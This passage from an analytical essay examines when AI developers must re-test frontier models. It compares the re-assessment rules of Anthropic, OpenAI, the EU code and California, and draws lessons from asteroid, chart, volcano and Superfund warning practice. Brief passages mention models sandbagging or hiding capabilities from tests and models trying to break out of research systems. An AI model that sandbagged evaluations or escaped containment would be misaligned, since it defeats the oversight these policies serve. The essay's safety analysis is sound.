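The objection that persuaded Anthropic was that attackers can use a rival's model if it offers the same capability without safeguards. This lowers *e* in the calculation. If half of the attackers whom monitoring would have stopped can switch to an equally capable model, the share of the loss prevented falls from 50% to 25%, and *k* must be above 20%, not 10%, for monitoring to be worthwhile. If every attacker can switch, monitoring prevents nothing. Open-weight models are four to five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, so a safeguard may prevent much of the harm at first and lose most of its effect within the year.

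But a few months can be enough time to fix the worst flaws, and the argument is much stronger against pausing than against ordinary safeguards. A developer that stops training may fall behind, whereas one that filters weapons requests loses some computing power and annoys some customers but can keep building models. Anthropic's own policy reflects this difference, since it keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do but makes its commitments to delay conditional on theirs. The collective action problem therefore explains why Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise to stop, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the rule that doubt should count as danger. Anthropic could have kept that rule for every safeguard it can run without falling behind.

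Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, has criticised version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly choices the company had made anyway, including very aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes take precautions without a rule that forces it to, but outsiders can't infer from them what it will do the next time a result is unclear and a competitor is close behind.

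A legal requirement would deal with the competitors more directly, because a rule that binds every developer doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026) proposes principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A law would still have to specify a default for inconclusive results. If it applied only to models with a *demonstrated* dangerous capability, it would give every developer the same reason to avoid the test that might demonstrate one.

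## When to test again

A developer eventually has to test again, because precautions against an unconfirmed danger cost money and hinder users, and a test result becomes weaker evidence of safety as it ages. A *re-assessment trigger* is an event, or a length of time, that obliges the developer to do so. Without one, a busy team can keep postponing a test that found nothing last time.

### Five kinds of trigger

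| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Gradual change from any source, including changes that nobody noticed | Sudden changes between two test dates |
| Growth in training compute or scores | New and retrained models | New methods that work on the same weights; narrow skills that general scores hide |
| Changed deployment | New tools, users or permissions that the developer adds | Whatever outsiders build for themselves; falling prices |
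| Better elicitation methods | Old failures that a new method could turn into successes | Methods that the developer hasn't heard of |
| Incidents | Dangers that the tests missed altogether | Harm that nobody has caused yet, or that nobody has traced to the model |

In the Heron example, a trigger based on compute or scores would catch the retraining in May if it was extensive enough. A deployment trigger would miss the hobbyist's software for running several copies together, because the developer was still offering Heron in the same way. Somebody on the staff would have to hear about the software and realise that it mattered. Probably only a scheduled review of the whole threat model would catch the criminal group's new service before the first attack.

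Elapsed time is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed a change. Waiting for a jump in capability before testing is also a bit circular, because a developer needs some test to detect the jump. In practice, developers use cheap automated tests to decide when to run expensive ones. But a saturated test can't detect a jump, and a general benchmark may not show an improvement in one risky field.

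Testing only on a fixed schedule would waste effort when little is changing and be too slow when a lot is. A better approach is to set a maximum time between tests and to test sooner if any of the other triggers occurs.

### Anthropic's move from test dates to report dates

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, came close to that arrangement. It required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model qualified after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also ask for a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing.

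Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training method. Using twice the computing and a method twice as efficient counts as a fourfold increase. Anthropic measured the increase since the last full assessment, not since the previous model, so two doublings in a row would lead to a new test.

The six-month limit covered improvements that don't show up in training compute. Anthropic set it in calendar time because it had no metric for how much new methods had improved a model. This was crude, but it meant somebody had to re-examine an unchanged model even if nobody had noticed a problem.

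Until October 2024, the limit was three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months after finding that the shorter cycle made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, sets deadlines for reports but not for tests. The Risk Report due every three to six months must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't limit how old those results can be. Anthropic could therefore publish on time using results from tests it ran two reports ago.

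Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has analysed.

Both rules depend on somebody at Anthropic making a determination. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the day staff start using the model, so a slow determination doesn't make the analysis late. The point of comparison also moves, because an analysis in a system card counts. A series of models, each slightly better than the last, might therefore never include one that is "significantly more capable", whereas under the 2025 rule their gains would eventually have added up to a fourfold increase. The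 harm should be limited, since the system cards contain some analysis and the next full report is at most six months away, but the 2025 rule was better at getting old models retested.

### Deployment triggers and alert thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on changes in deployment. It applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards reports don't address. Examples include:

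- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agent that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights; and
- an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

These are good times to test again, since each can give someone new abilities. But the framework sets no time limit, so if OpenAI leaves a model alone, the original result can stand indefinitely unless OpenAI learns of better elicitation techniques. OpenAI says it watches for such techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed".

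The gap is widest for open-weight models such as gpt-oss. Releasing the weights is the last important deployment decision OpenAI makes about such a model. After that, nothing will set off a deployment trigger, although outsiders can keep improving the model for years.

A developer can run some tests continuously instead of choosing an interval. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has had teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is practical because software carries out the tests, but nobody could run an eight-week laboratory trial with human novices in the same way.

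Google DeepMind allows for the gap between tests by using *alert thresholds*. It sets each threshold below the dangerous level of capability, with enough of a safety buffer that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level.

The longer a developer waits between tests, the bigger the buffer has to be. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer. If a developer with that buffer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that barely avoided the alert will still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5 at the next test. This works if ability grows steadily with compute, but fails if ability jumps suddenly or a new scaffold improves the model without extra training. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with more general requirements, saying the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict the right size with confidence.

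### What the EU and California require

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. Companies that sign the code must run the light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, affordances (such as the tools a model can use) or *inference compute* (the computing a model uses while working on a task).

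AISI's experiment with token budgets shows why inference compute belongs on the list, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy names it as a trigger.

A signatory must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again under certain conditions afterwards. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This avoids pointless work, but the signatory decides which parts those are and could easily mistake an outdated result for a current one.

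Under the code, an accident at another company can also require a signatory to review its framework. Each signatory must reassess its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to doubt that the framework is adequate. One such reason is a serious incident or near miss, involving the signatory's own models or similar ones, that suggests the signatory's risks are no longer acceptable. On that wording, the Hugging Face break-in could have obliged OpenAI's competitors to review their frameworks too.

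OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company means to comply with the code and with California law. OpenAI will carry out a new assessment and update its report on a model if something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risks, such as further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if:

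- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month; or
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The exemption for unchanged capabilities is the most worrying. A developer would need a new test to find out whether capabilities have changed, so one that hasn't tested recently may just be assuming that they haven't. It might also take "capabilities" to mean what the weights could do on release day, and so exempt a model that people have since learned to use much better. The exemption for an imminent release is reasonable if attackers always move to the newest model, but they may prefer an older one with weaker safeguards.

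OpenAI also says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, whereas the code makes them a duty. (The document is a public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU, so the full version could be stricter.)

A more promising part of the document has OpenAI record its reasons for accepting a risk, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. Each condition can serve as a trigger specific to one argument. For example, Heron's developer might have written in March that its conclusion assumed nobody could get several copies to work together. When the hobbyist's software came out in June, anyone who reread that sentence would have known to revisit the conclusion.

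California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If outsiders built better scaffolding for a model, the developer wouldn't have to publish a new report, because it hasn't modified or deployed anything.

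The quarterly summaries that large developers send to California cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. That wording seems to leave open whether a developer must run a new assessment every quarter or only summarise those it has already run. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that developers must also review their frameworks once a year and publish changes within 30 days. These requirements do more to keep the frameworks current than to keep evaluation results up to date.

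The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer may therefore have to assess a hazard for California that its own policy wouldn't require it to track.

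The rules differ most in how they treat a model that its developer has left unchanged:

| Rule | How long an old test result can stand for an unchanged model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Until six months of better elicitation methods have accumulated |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No stated limit, though a new report is due every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No stated limit |
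| EU code | Six months between reports on a signatory's most capable models, with exemptions |
| California | No stated limit, though summaries on internal use are due every three months or on another schedule |

### Vague commitments and late tests

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, the group of criteria that includes continuous monitoring. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% overall.

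The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their practice, and they predate both Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. But Stelling and colleagues' complaint about phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" still applies to rules about timing. For example, OpenAI's statement that it "may from time to time" run a test sets no deadline for running it.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its own deadline. It said the risk was minimal, which is almost certainly right. If the chance of a dangerous capability coming within reach is 3% a month, a three-day delay raises the estimated risk by about 0.3 percentage points. At the same time, Anthropic admitted to weak elicitation, which could have mattered far more because it limits what a test can find whenever it is run.

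The disclosure was possible only because the old policy contained a firm deadline. Companies may become less willing to set one now that missing it can be expensive. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, seek access to models or recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A law that punishes companies for breaking commitments they write themselves gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the maximum interval between tests themselves.

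### Working out an interval

Three months and six months are round numbers, but a developer can derive an interval from the ageing formula. Let *p* be the estimate just after a test, *h* the monthly chance that a danger comes within reach, and *a* the highest estimate the developer will tolerate before it tests again. Setting the formula equal to *a* and solving for the time in months gives

*t* = ln((1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)) / ln(1 − *h*)

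One sensible choice for *a* is the point at which the next safeguard becomes worth its cost. For monitoring, that was 10% in the earlier example, which leaves the developer this long before it must either test again or start monitoring:

| Estimate just after the test | *h* = 1% | *h* = 3% | *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a perfect test) | 10.5 months | 3.5 months | 1 month |
| 4.8% (a sensitive test) | 5.6 months | 1.9 months | about 16 days |
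| 16.7% (a weak test) | already too high | already too high | already too high |

If *h* is 3%, even a perfect test can be relied on for only three and a half months. After the weak test, no interval is safe, so the developer should start monitoring straight away or find a better test.

The same formula gives the highest *h* at which a fixed testing interval is still short enough. With a starting estimate of 4.8% and a limit of 10%, that is about 0.9% a month for a six-month interval and about 1.9% a month for a three-month interval. Assuming *h* is that low looks optimistic for cyber capabilities, at least for a model that came close to the threshold, given how much AISI gained just by raising the token budget.

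If the developer keeps testing every *t* months and the model keeps failing, the estimate just before each test settles at

(1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ) / *s*

where *s* is the sensitivity of the test. For monthly tests this is the *h*/*s* that Watkins and colleagues found for polio, and it depends on the same assumption that repeated tests don't share a blind spot.

This can be used to judge Anthropic's decision to test half as often but more thoroughly. Suppose *h* is 3%, and a quick test every three months catches 40% of dangerous models. The estimate then peaks at about 22%. If a thorough test every six months catches 80%, the peak is about 21%, so waiting is no worse. If the thorough test catches only 60%, the peak rises to 28%, and the quick tests are better. Anthropic's reasoning was sound in principle, but the longer interval is justified only if the thorough tests catch far more dangerous models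 than the quick ones.

*h* is hard to measure because a developer would have to retest old models with new methods, when it would naturally move on to the next model. If it retested ten models that had all failed a test six months earlier, and found that two could now pass, its best estimate of *h* would be about 3.7% a month. With only ten models, though, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 13%. The model that starts at 4.8% could therefore take anywhere from two weeks to 13 months to reach 10%.

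More data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Progress is uneven, so a model may stay below the threshold for a year and then cross it the day someone releases a new tool. An average from last year's models may also be a poor guide to a new model that is closer to the threshold, or to a different hazard. The formula is therefore better used to reject intervals that are clearly too long than to pick an exact date, and the other triggers should stay in place for sudden changes.

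### When a new test isn't worth running

A test costs money, takes expert time, and may delay a release. It isn't worth running if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and monitors it for that reason. Using the invented figures from earlier, monitoring costs $100 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected loss for each percentage point of that chance. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models, there is a 16% chance that it will find the capability, in which case the monitoring continues. There is an 84% chance that it won't, in which case the estimate drops to 4.8% and stopping the monitoring saves a net $52 million a year. The expected value of running the test is therefore 0.84 × $52 million, or about $44 million.

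A test that catches only 20% of dangerous models would leave the estimate at 16.7% even if it found nothing. Monitoring would still be worth its cost, so no result could change the decision, and the test would be useless for that purpose even if it were free.

The $44 million figure is also far too high, because it is based on the estimate staying at 4.8% for a year. With *h* at 3%, the estimate passes 10% after 1.9 months and the monitoring has to start again. The expected saving then falls to a little over $3 million.

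A result showing that a model has the capability stays useful for longer, because a demonstrated ability lasts. On the same figures, withholding a model known to have the capability would be worth about $100 million a year more than just monitoring it, so a 16% chance of finding this out is worth about $16 million a year. In this example, most of the test's value comes from the chance of revealing a danger. A developer that wouldn't change its plans after a bad result has much less reason to pay for the test.

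A new test is also pointless if it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, either because the test is saturated or because the model is sandbagging. The result won't change the estimate, and the money would be better spent on a harder test or on finding out whether the model is sandbagging.

A developer can check for both problems by writing down the possible results in advance and what it would do after each. If every result leads to the same action, the developer should change the test or skip it. This would also answer Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2, which was what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision.

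A test that won't affect the immediate decision can still be worth running. Retesting old models is the most direct way to learn about *h*, and a regulator or customer may use the result to make a different decision.

A developer that would rather not know what a test would show can also claim that no result would change its decision. This claim is most believable when the developer has already adopted the safeguards that a bad result would require. If it has no safeguards in place, the claim means that it would ignore a bad result. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons in any case, so another test at that threshold would change little. A test of whether the model could help design a novel weapon might still lead Anthropic to widen those protections.

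## How other warning services treat hazards that nobody has re-checked

Even good triggers don't help if nobody can run the tests they call for. Agencies that track asteroids, chart the sea, monitor volcanoes and supervise polluted land often have this problem, and their rules generally keep a question open until someone has the evidence to close it. Emergency alerts, by contrast, usually expire unless someone renews them.

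### Asteroids that astronomers have lost

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the European Space Agency (ESA) each publish a list of asteroids that have some chance of hitting the Earth within about a century. Most are there because astronomers haven't observed them enough to know their orbits well. NASA described the method in an early guide to Sentry, JPL's monitoring system. A computer creates thousands of "virtual asteroids", spread across the range of orbits that fit the observations, and follows them forward in time. Only one of them is real. If two out of 100,000 hit the Earth in 2040, the chance of an impact that year is about 1 in 50,000. Astronomers call a virtual asteroid on a collision course a *virtual impactor*.

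New observations usually narrow the range of possible orbits until no virtual impactors are left. ESA removes an asteroid from its risk list when an updated orbit gives no virtual impactors in the next 100 years (ESA, *Removed from Risk List*). JPL removes one when observations have eliminated every potential impact it had detected (NASA, *Removed Objects*). ESA's *Objects removed from Risk List* shows 855 removals between late April 2022 and mid-November 2026, or about 16 a month.

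Neither agency's rule allows it to remove an asteroid just because the last observation is old. An asteroid moving away from the Earth soon becomes too faint for any telescope, and if astronomers saw it for only a few days, they may not know where to look when it comes back. NASA's guide, in a copy archived in 2008, describes lost objects as "permanent residents" of the list for all practical purposes, since their removal may depend on somebody finding them again by luck.

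ESA's *Lost NEOs (part 1)*, from about 2014, estimates that around 90% of the asteroids that could hit Earth were lost. One of them, 1979 XB, could be anywhere in the sky the next time it is close enough to see. On 30 November 2026, ESA had 2,219 asteroids on its risk list, about 5% of all known near-Earth asteroids.

### How astronomers cleared 2006 QV89

Astronomers can sometimes rule out an impact without finding the asteroid. They did this in 2019 for 2006 QV89, an object 20 to 50 metres across that they had observed for only ten days in 2006. According to ESA (2019), it had a 1-in-7,000 chance of hitting the Earth on 9 September 2019.

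By mid-July the asteroid could have been anywhere along a stretch of sky roughly 30 degrees long, or 60 times the width of the Moon. But the orbits leading to a September impact were very precisely constrained, because they had to meet the Earth on a known date. In early July, all of them would have put the asteroid in a patch of sky about one-thirtieth as wide as the Moon. On 4 and 5 July, ESA and the European Southern Observatory (ESO) photographed that patch with the Very Large Telescope in Chile, and the asteroid wasn't there.

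The absence of an asteroid from a photograph is evidence that it isn't there only if the photograph would have shown it. *Elimination of a virtual impactor of 2006 QV89 via deep non-detection* (2021) describes how the astronomers made sure of this. They expected a magnitude of 23.7 based on the 2006 measurements (higher magnitudes are fainter). Those measurements were unreliable, though, and small asteroids are often elongated, so they can dim a lot as they rotate. The astronomers therefore planned to detect anything down to magnitude 26, about eight times fainter than they expected. An asteroid that faint would be about 10 metres across and would do little or no harm if it hit.

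The astronomers then calculated that even an object of magnitude 26, in the worst part of the patch on the worse night, would have produced a signal 5.7 times the background noise. They also added artificial objects of known brightness to the images and could still see them after processing. Observing on two nights helped too, because background stars that might hide the asteroid on the first night would affect a different part of the patch on the second.

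The paper puts the chance that the asteroid was present but undetected at less than three in a trillion. That figure covers only random noise and leaves out more likely errors, such as miscalculating where to point the telescope. But the search would have been convincing even with a generous allowance for mistakes. If there was a 1% chance of missing the asteroid for any reason, finding nothing would still have cut the chance of impact from 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 700,000.

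AI testers could borrow the idea of the artificial objects by training a model to hide a skill they know it has, then checking whether their usual elicitation brings the skill out. This would give a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity, though a skill the model was trained to hide might be easier or harder to find than one it hid by itself.

The July search ruled out only the 2019 impact. David Tholen, the astronomer leading the effort to find the asteroid, said there was a big difference between "knowing where a hazardous asteroid isn't, and knowing where it is". An impact in 2020 was still possible, as were nearly two dozen others over the next hundred years (University of Hawaiʻi, 2019).

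Tholen had photographed part of the larger region on 14 July with a wide-field telescope in Hawaii and found at least a dozen candidates. Two days later, a protest on Maunakea stopped work at the telescopes there, so he couldn't check the candidates. Marco Micheli of ESA tried the best one from Spain, but after two hours of observing he couldn't convincingly tell it from electronic noise. When the Hawaiian telescope reopened in August, Tholen needed only four minutes of data to confirm that this candidate was 2006 QV89. After astronomers announced the recovery, JPL ruled out every possible impact for the next century in little more than an hour. ESA's *2006 QV89 direct observations allow its complete removal from the risk list* (2019) also distinguishes July's partial clearance from August's full one.

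The asteroid was about three degrees from its predicted position and almost exactly as bright as expected, so the July conclusion was correct. Astronomers got a second check of the method from another asteroid, 2021 RF12. They looked where a virtual impactor would have been and found nothing, and Tholen later recovered the real asteroid and confirmed that it was no threat (International Asteroid Warning Network [IAWN], 2022).

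JPL, ESA and two other organisations have since agreed on a procedure for such searches, the Minor Planet Center's *Protocol for Negative Observations for Virtual Impactors*. It covers asteroids that nobody can recover, or whose possible positions span too much sky to search.

Negative results from old photographs need more caution, because the photographs were taken for other purposes. When 2024 YR4 became a concern in early 2025, several teams looked for it in images going back to 2012 and didn't find it. Micheli (2025), in *2024 YR4 Astrometry at IAWN*, advised using these negative results only as a "last resort measure". The asteroid might have been fainter than expected, hidden by a star, or in a gap between the camera's chips, and some of the images weren't sensitive enough to show it. An AI developer should be just as careful about citing old tests of general ability, or a lack of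 reported problems in public use, as evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill.

### Doubtful dangers on nautical charts

Hydrographic offices, the national agencies that make nautical charts, can't send a survey ship every time a captain reports a rock. They put the danger on the chart with a label showing what they don't know. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets the common rules, and IHO's *Existence Doubtful Definition/Guidance* (2018) reproduces the ones for doubtful dangers:

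- *PA*, position approximate: nobody has accurately determined where the danger is, or it moves.
- *PD*, position doubtful: people have reported the danger in several places, and nobody has confirmed it in any of them.
- *SD*, sounding doubtful: the water over a shoal or rock may be shallower than the chart shows.
- *ED*, existence doubtful: there may be a danger, but nobody has confirmed it.
- *Rep*, reported: someone has reported a danger that nobody has confirmed. Cartographers can add the year, as in "Rep (1973)".

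The year helps sailors judge the report. Under the IHO rules, an unconfirmed report becomes more dubious as it gets older, "especially in well-frequented waters". Each ship that passes safely is weak evidence that the rock doesn't exist, and in a busy shipping lane that evidence accumulates. In a remote sea, the report could be a century old without anyone having tested it. Even in busy waters, age alone isn't grounds for removing the danger from the chart, though the IHO asks offices to review old labels and delete those that no longer seem to describe an actual or possible danger.

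The two most similar labels, *ED* and *Rep*, caused an argument. In IHO's *Existence Doubtful (ED)* (2014), the chairman of the working group on chart standards proposed dropping *ED* and using only *Rep*, leaving sailors to judge how likely each danger was to exist. The chairman of the data quality group also saw no use for *ED*, because he couldn't imagine a captain choosing to sail over a danger marked that way.

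Rob Heeley of NOAA, the US agency that charts American waters, gave an example of how the label *ED* (existence doubtful) could cause an accident. A professional sailor reports a danger and the cartographer marks it *ED*. A month later, the captain of a cruise ship takes this to mean that the hydrographic office thinks the danger probably doesn't exist, ignores it and hits it. Heeley wanted to use *Rep* (reported) for a danger that someone had credibly reported, and *ED* for one that the office had a reason to doubt. If large ships kept crossing a charted wreck that was supposedly only 2 metres below the surface, he would mark the wreck *ED*, but he wouldn't delete it without a survey.

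The working group kept both labels, and in 2018 NOAA proposed rewriting the definition of *ED* in line with Heeley's distinction. That distinction would also be useful for AI. The first sign that a model might be dangerous and an old warning that now looks mistaken could both count as inconclusive, but they give a reader quite different reasons to worry.

To disprove a danger, a survey has to cover every place it could reasonably be. The 2008 edition of the IHO's survey standard, S-44, recommends a search radius at least three times the uncertainty in the reported position, estimated at 95% confidence. If a captain's report could be wrong by one nautical mile, the search radius is three miles and the area is about 28 square miles. If it could be wrong by two miles, the area is about 113 square miles, so a vague report takes much more surveying to disprove than a precise one. If the search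 finds nothing, the responsible agency still has to decide whether to keep the danger on the chart or delete it.

Sandy Island was easier to disprove because it was supposed to be about 24 kilometres long. A whaling ship, the *Velocity*, reported it in the Coral Sea in 1876, and it stayed on some maps and charts for more than a century. In November 2012, scientists on the Australian research ship *Southern Surveyor* noticed that their scientific maps showed an island where the ship's navigation chart showed deep water. They sailed there and found no island, and the water was never less than about 1,300 metres deep. A comment in the IHO's papers suggests that the *Velocity*'s crew probably saw floating volcanic debris.

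French hydrographers removed Sandy Island from their charts in 1979, but it remained in other databases and on Google's maps. A rule that keeps dangers listed until someone disproves them will also preserve mistakes, and a correction in one place may not reach every copy. On nautical charts these mistakes are usually worth accepting, because a ship can detour around an imaginary island but may sink if it hits an uncharted reef.

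### Volcanoes with too few instruments

The US Geological Survey normally gives a volcano one of four alert levels: Normal, Advisory, Watch or Warning. It uses a separate status, Unassigned, when there aren't enough instruments on the ground to establish that the volcano's activity is at its background level. A lack of warning signs isn't enough for a rating of Normal, because signs might go undetected without instruments.

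Observatories can still issue a warning for an unassigned volcano if satellites, distant instruments or witnesses detect activity. When the activity dies down, they return the volcano to Unassigned rather than Normal. Bogoslof, a volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands with no monitoring instruments of its own, began a long series of explosions in December 2016. The Alaska Volcano Observatory tracked them with satellites and with instruments on other islands. After the eruption ended in 2017, the observatory returned Bogoslof to Unassigned because it couldn't confirm that the volcano was at its normal background level.

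The observatory also moves a volcano from Normal to Unassigned when the instruments monitoring it fail. The volcano may not have changed, but the observatory can no longer support its earlier assessment. This is a good model for handling a stale AI evaluation. If Heron gained new tools in June and nobody repeated the test, its developer could withdraw the finding that ruled out the danger without claiming that Heron had become dangerous.

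An "unassigned" status doesn't show how worried anyone should be. A remote volcano and one near a busy flight path can both have it. The Geological Survey separately ranks volcanoes by the threat they pose, which helps it decide where more monitoring is most urgent. An AI developer with a long list of untested hazards would need a similar ranking.

### Polluted sites with a missing answer

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up the country's most contaminated land. If a cleanup leaves hazardous substances at a site, the law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review it at least every five years. EPA reviewers ask three questions:

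- Is the cleanup working as intended?
- Are the original assumptions about exposure, toxicity and cleanup levels still valid?
- Has any other information come to light that casts doubt on whether the site is safe?

The second question is especially relevant to AI because it covers results that have gone out of date even though nothing at the site has changed. For example, a barrier over contaminated soil may be intact, but new research could show that the chemical underneath is harmful at much lower doses than anyone thought.

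Reviewers who lack the information to decide whether a cleanup is protective can make a finding of *protectiveness deferred*. They might do this if, for example, nobody has checked whether solvent vapour is seeping from the groundwater into nearby houses.

When a finding on whether a cleanup is protective is deferred, EPA guidance requires the report to identify the missing information, the work needed to get it and roughly how long that work will take. Once the work is done, EPA issues an addendum with the finding. The next full five-year review is still due on its original date.

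If the follow-up work is late, the site remains deferred. The finding doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work on time, but the report includes a promised date, so a delay is easy to spot. The reviews can stop only when the remaining contamination is low enough for people to use the site without restrictions.

For an inconclusive AI evaluation, this would mean recording exactly what the testing left unresolved as well as the verdict. Heron's developer could write that testers ran out of time after six of the nine steps, that a team will attempt the other three with a larger token budget, and that the developer expects an answer within eight weeks.

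### Alerts that expire

Emergency agencies in many countries use the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format for sending the same warning to phones, broadcasters and sirens. OASIS, an industry standards body, published version 1.2 in 2010. An alert can include an expiry time, after which it lapses. If the danger continues, the agency has to send an update that replaces the earlier alert. If the danger ends early, the agency can cancel the alert.

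The general standard makes the expiry time optional. If the sender leaves it out, each recipient can decide when to stop treating the alert as current, so a phone network and a broadcaster might drop the same warning at different times.

When an alert expires, the public can't tell whether the danger is over or the agency has failed to renew the alert, perhaps because a storm cut off its power. The protocol lets an agency end a warning more clearly by sending a message marked "AllClear", which means the event no longer poses a threat.

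### Which warnings should lapse

| Service | Status while the question is open | If nobody acts | Evidence needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid risk lists | Listed, with a probability of impact | The asteroid stays on the list | Observations that exclude every listed impact |
| Nautical charts | Charted as *Rep*, *ED* or another doubtful label | The danger stays on the chart | A survey of the whole area where it could be, or other data good enough to disprove it |
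| US volcano alerts | Unassigned | The volcano stays unassigned | Enough ground instruments to show normal background activity |
| Superfund reviews | Protectiveness deferred | The finding stays deferred, and the next review is still due | The missing information, followed by a new finding |
| Common Alerting Protocol | Alert in effect | The alert lapses at its expiry time, if it has one | None for a lapse; the agency can cancel the alert if the danger ends early |

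The best default depends largely on how long a danger lasts if left alone. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a storm is dangerous, and storms of this kind have a 50% chance of ending each hour. Six hours later, with no further news, the chance that the storm is still dangerous is 0.9 × 0.5⁶, or about 1.4%. Keeping the alert in force would mostly teach people to ignore alerts. If a hydrographer is 90% sure that there is a rock at a certain spot, and nobody checks for a century, the chance that a rock is there is still about 90%.

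A dangerous ability in a fixed set of weights does not go away over time, so a warning about it should stay open until someone has evidence that the ability is absent or no longer matters. An automatic expiry date would also give developers an incentive not to retest, because they could get rid of a warning by waiting.

It makes more sense to put an expiry date on a *reassuring* result. The volcano service comes closest to this, since it stops calling a volcano Normal when it loses the instruments that justified the label. An AI developer could likewise let "ruled out" lapse after a set period unless someone confirmed it again, and leave "inconclusive" in place indefinitely. The two defaults are consistent because both protect people against a danger that nobody is checking.

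### Where the comparison with AI fails

A better telescope shows astronomers more precisely where an asteroid is going, but it doesn't change the orbit. Once they know the orbit well enough, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century, as Tholen's four minutes of data did for 2006 QV89. Better elicitation also reveals something that already existed, since the ability was latent in the model's weights. But attackers can often use the same method. When someone publishes better scaffolding, testers can measure the model more accurately, and attackers get a more dangerous tool. No AI evaluation can therefore show that a model will be safe for the next century.

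Uncertainty about a lost asteroid's position grows with time. NASA's guide describes how a swarm of virtual asteroids, which represent the real one's possible positions, spreads out along the orbit until it forms a long, thin tube. Astronomers can calculate this spread from the laws of motion, but AI developers can only guess how quickly uncertainty about a model's capabilities grows after an evaluation.

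It's also much harder to know where to look with AI. The search for 2006 QV89 worked because every orbit leading to the September impact passed through one tiny patch of sky. The nearest equivalent in AI is a bottleneck assessment. If every route to the harm required the skill being tested, strong testers could rule out a lot of danger with one test by showing that the model couldn't supply that skill. But attackers may find a route that avoids the bottleneck, and nothing like orbital mechanics can prove that no such route exists.

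Repeated searches of the same area for a shipwreck are much better evidence than repeated tests of a model that may be sandbagging, because the model, unlike a wreck, could respond to each test by hiding what it can do.

Keeping a hazard open is also more burdensome in AI. ESA can leave 2,219 asteroids on a list because almost none of them require action. An unresolved AI hazard may mean blocked requests, expensive monitoring or a delayed release, so the developer has a strong reason to want it closed, whereas JPL has no commercial interest in whether an asteroid looks safe.

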